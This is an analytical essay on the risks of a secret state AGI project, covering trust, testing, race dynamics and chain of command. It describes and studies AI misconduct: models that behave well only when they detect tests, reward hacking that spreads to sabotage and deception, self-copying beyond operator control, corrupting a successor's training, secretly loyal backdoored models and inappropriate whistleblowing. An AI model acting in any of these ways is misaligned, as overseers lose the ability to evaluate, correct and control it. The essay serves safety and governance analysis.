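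Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe's argument that secrecy can also severely damage deliberation within an organization. American nuclear weapons designers, for example, could not see many of the accident reports on their own bombs.

Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. No competitor would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. Merging developers into one project would also make it harder to follow CNAS's advice to buy from two independent developers, because a second model from the same project might share the first one's flaws.

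Some writers accept the idea of a state project and propose ways to make it safer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) identifies seven features that could reduce the risks of a project under direct government control. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) discuss protection against spies as well as control of the AI and the chain of command. Neither proposal binds a government, so the project's leaders would have to want these safeguards.

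### Trust as the bottleneck

A state running a secret AI project might want alignment methods because it could not make full use of its own system without them. Because capable models need broad access to be most useful, CNAS expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on military AI.

Misplaced trust in a model might do irreversible damage in two kinds of work, hacking and AI research. A model with strong hacking skills could copy itself to outside computers and keep running there, where its operators couldn't control it. A model that helps with AI research could slip its own tendencies into its successor's training data, or overlook the successor's faults when evaluating it, so one misaligned model could corrupt every model that followed.

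Aschenbrenner expected a secret state project to use AI systems to automate AI research and to defend the country against hackers. Because the project would depend on this work, its leaders would face the question of whether they could trust the systems early on. A military that used AI mostly for paperwork could ignore that question for years.

A state project that trained its own model would have all the training records, which would give it an advantage over an agency that buys its models. According to CNAS, even full access to a finished model does not make its alignment easy to verify, because much depends on what happened during training. Developers guard their training records as trade secrets.

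The bottleneck argument is convincing about what leaders would want, but they need confidence in a system to deploy it, and that confidence can be mistaken. They can also decide to require less confidence, as Hegseth did when he told the Pentagon to accept the risks of imperfect alignment.

### What tests can show

Military services buy systems based on qualities they can test, and a secret project would probably judge its own models in much the same way. Such tests are less reliable when models recognise them, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did far more often than its predecessor. CNAS reports that this awareness seems to increase sharply with more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. Reinforcement learning has also been a major source of recent gains in capability, so the most capable model may also be the best at recognising tests.

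Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of risky situations when it thinks the situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, the testers will measure

5% × 20% = 1%.

The next version recognises 98 percent of tests and is otherwise the same. The testers now measure

5% × 2% = 0.1%.

The new version looks ten times safer but would behave just as badly once deployed. A buyer who compared vendors by this figure would favour models that are better at recognising tests, even if no vendor had tried to cheat.

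Training records can also mislead inspectors. Models that learn to cheat for rewards can become more inclined to sabotage and deceive in general. CNAS describes research in which developers reduced this effect by telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable. An inspector who found that permission in the records might reject the safer model.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that even a leading developer cannot yet rule out misalignment by testing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely in its models, but acknowledged that the models might recognise tests more often than the company believed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was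 low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The review was fairly brief. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing. Still, their main reason for thinking the risk was low would not hold for a state project, because its purpose would be to build much more capable models.

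A secret project would also be harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on extensive access to the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. A government could give outside evaluators security clearances and show them everything, but forbid them from telling the public even that they had objected.

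CNAS recommends testing models on realistic copies of military networks, similar to the ranges where cyber units train, so that models have fewer clues that they are being tested. These copies would take time to build and run, and the military has skipped simpler tests under schedule pressure. Scharre (2021) writes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that the V-22 Osprey program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition because it was behind schedule. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 service members.

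### The race model

The best-known mathematical account of how rivalry affects safety comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

score = capability − safety,

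and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, there is a disaster for everyone.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity". A team with enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

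Suppose there are two teams, μ is 1, enmity is 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both start with a safety level of 0.8, and one considers cutting it by 0.01. The cut would raise its chance of winning by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 to the team and losing is worth nothing, so the cut gains it

0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008.

The cut also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens about half the time. This costs it

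0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

The gain is larger, so the team cuts safety. Its rival reasons the same way, and both keep cutting until their safety level reaches 0.5, where the gain from a further cut equals the loss. If enmity were 0.5 instead of 1, the difference in value between winning and losing would be half as large. Even at complete safety, a team would then gain no more from a cut than it would lose, so neither would make one. Doubling enmity from 0.5 to 1 therefore raises the chance of disaster from zero to 50 percent.

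The general formula for teams that know nobody's capability is

safety = μ ÷ (enmity × number of teams),

up to a maximum of 1. It shows why merging labs might help and why it might not. With μ at 1, five labs with an enmity of 0.4 would choose a safety level of 0.5. If they merged into two national projects and enmity rose to 1, the level would still be 0.5, and the merger would have achieved nothing.

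If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, again up to 1. This supports Aschenbrenner's concern about theft. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.4 ahead has a safety level of 0.4, but one whose rival has just stolen its model has a safety level close to 0.

In the model, teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about anyone's capability. That seems to favour secrecy, but the model has each team choose its safety level only once, and no team has to check whether a rival is keeping a promise. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms that can change speed at any time. When the danger is moderate, they may settle into either racing or mutual restraint. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites a finding that hidden capabilities make such restraint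 harder to sustain. A secret project may therefore avoid alarming its rivals for a while, but it makes an agreement to slow down harder to keep.

### Whether unsafe AI gives a state an advantage

Scharre, who works at CNAS, doubts that military AI is an arms race. Under the definition he uses, two rivals are in an arms race when their military spending grows by more than 10 percent a year, instead of the normal 4 or 5. In 2020, AI research made up only about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. AI is also a general technology, more like electricity than a missile.

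The spending figure is out of date, because the Pentagon has since requested $55 billion for a single group working on autonomous systems. However, that request comes from one country and is mostly for drones, so it does not settle the question. The label also matters less because Scharre still expects states to cut corners on testing if they think their rivals are ahead, and he warns that talk of a race could itself encourage this.

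Scharre also thinks that militaries have a reason to resist this pressure because they want trustworthy, controllable systems, even if the testing takes longer. A stronger version of this argument is that an unsafe system brings no advantage, so a state gains nothing by building one first. The race model assumes the opposite, since in it caution can slow a team down but never speed it up.

The reply is strong for faults that appear early, since no general would hurry to field a drone that ignored its orders. It is weaker for a misaligned system that works well in battle for months and fails only when circumstances change. Militaries also tolerate considerable danger to their own people. Scharre notes that accidents outside war killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020.

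Later models differ on what self-interest would lead states to do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that it could lead rival countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, because a country that loses safely still gets something, which may be better than a risky chance of winning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more pessimistically, that if a disaster would ruin both countries whichever of them caused it, the shared loss cancels out of each one's calculation, and each acts on its fear of coming second. The disagreement seems to depend mainly on whether one country's restraint makes a disaster less likely or only means that its rival would cause it instead.

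Speed may also matter more than the alignment methods a project adopts. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that developers who replace their models twice as quickly have half as long to use each one for safety research. In Gan's model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates its own engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Raising safety research from 5 to 25 percent of their computing power lowers that chance to about 54 percent, while a shared rule that stretched the process to 69 months would lower it to about 4 percent. Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario rather than estimating it, so the comparison is more informative than the figures. It suggests that a state could devote much more computing power to alignment and still face great danger if it kept racing.

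Experts disagree about whether AI development should slow down. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage warns that rapid development is already leading developers to cut corners. Sarah Kreps argues that the greater danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to powerful AI. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute explains why that uncertainty may last. American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles, but superintelligence would leave no comparable trace.

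### Obedience to whom

If a state project produced obedient AI, the danger would depend on who gave the orders. Aschenbrenner warned that the head of a private lab could use superintelligence to overthrow the government, and would not need the staff's cooperation because AI would have replaced most of them. A president or general who controlled the same system could do this too.

Seizing power normally takes many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. Aschenbrenner argues that a government chain of command is safer than a company, partly because generals can refuse illegal orders. But the project could remove that check if its AI systems were obedient and replaced those generals and their troops.

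Forethought thinks a single project would make such a coup easier, because a small group could keep the best systems for itself. Someone inside could also train a model to be secretly loyal to them and to behave normally until they needed it. The model would then be aligned with that person rather than with the country.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, proposed a different design on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. AI systems would follow the law and their organization's rules instead of simply obeying a president or chief executive, and would report suspicious activity to several powerful people. Military leaders would probably dislike this because the systems could refuse their orders. They could also fairly object that a model might misjudge the law or report a legitimate secret operation. CNAS lists inappropriate whistleblowing among the ways a misaligned model might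 behave.

Different parts of a government could therefore want different systems.

| Who chooses the design | Whose orders the system follows | What it refuses | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| President or party leader | The leader's | Military orders without the leader's approval | The leader seizes power |
| Senior officers | Those of the officer in command | Orders from outside the chain of command | Officers seize power |
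| Legislature | Those of any authorized person acting lawfully | Unlawful orders, even from the president | The system misjudges a lawful order |

All three designs would behave the same way during ordinary, lawful work. Officials would need tests for hidden objectives, including secret loyalties, to find out which one they had. The risk of secret loyalties may give political leaders a stronger reason to pay for such tests than the fear of accidents does. Their predecessors sought control over nuclear weapons largely because they distrusted the people who might get hold of them.

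But a president who controlled the testing could use it to find secret loyalties that others had trained into the AI and ignore the ones he wanted. Congress would need its own testers with access to the models, much as Holifield's committee could send its members to inspect nuclear bases. Aschenbrenner notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the AI project's key officials. Confirmation would give senators some say over who ran the project, but they would still need testing to learn whether the AI had secret loyalties.
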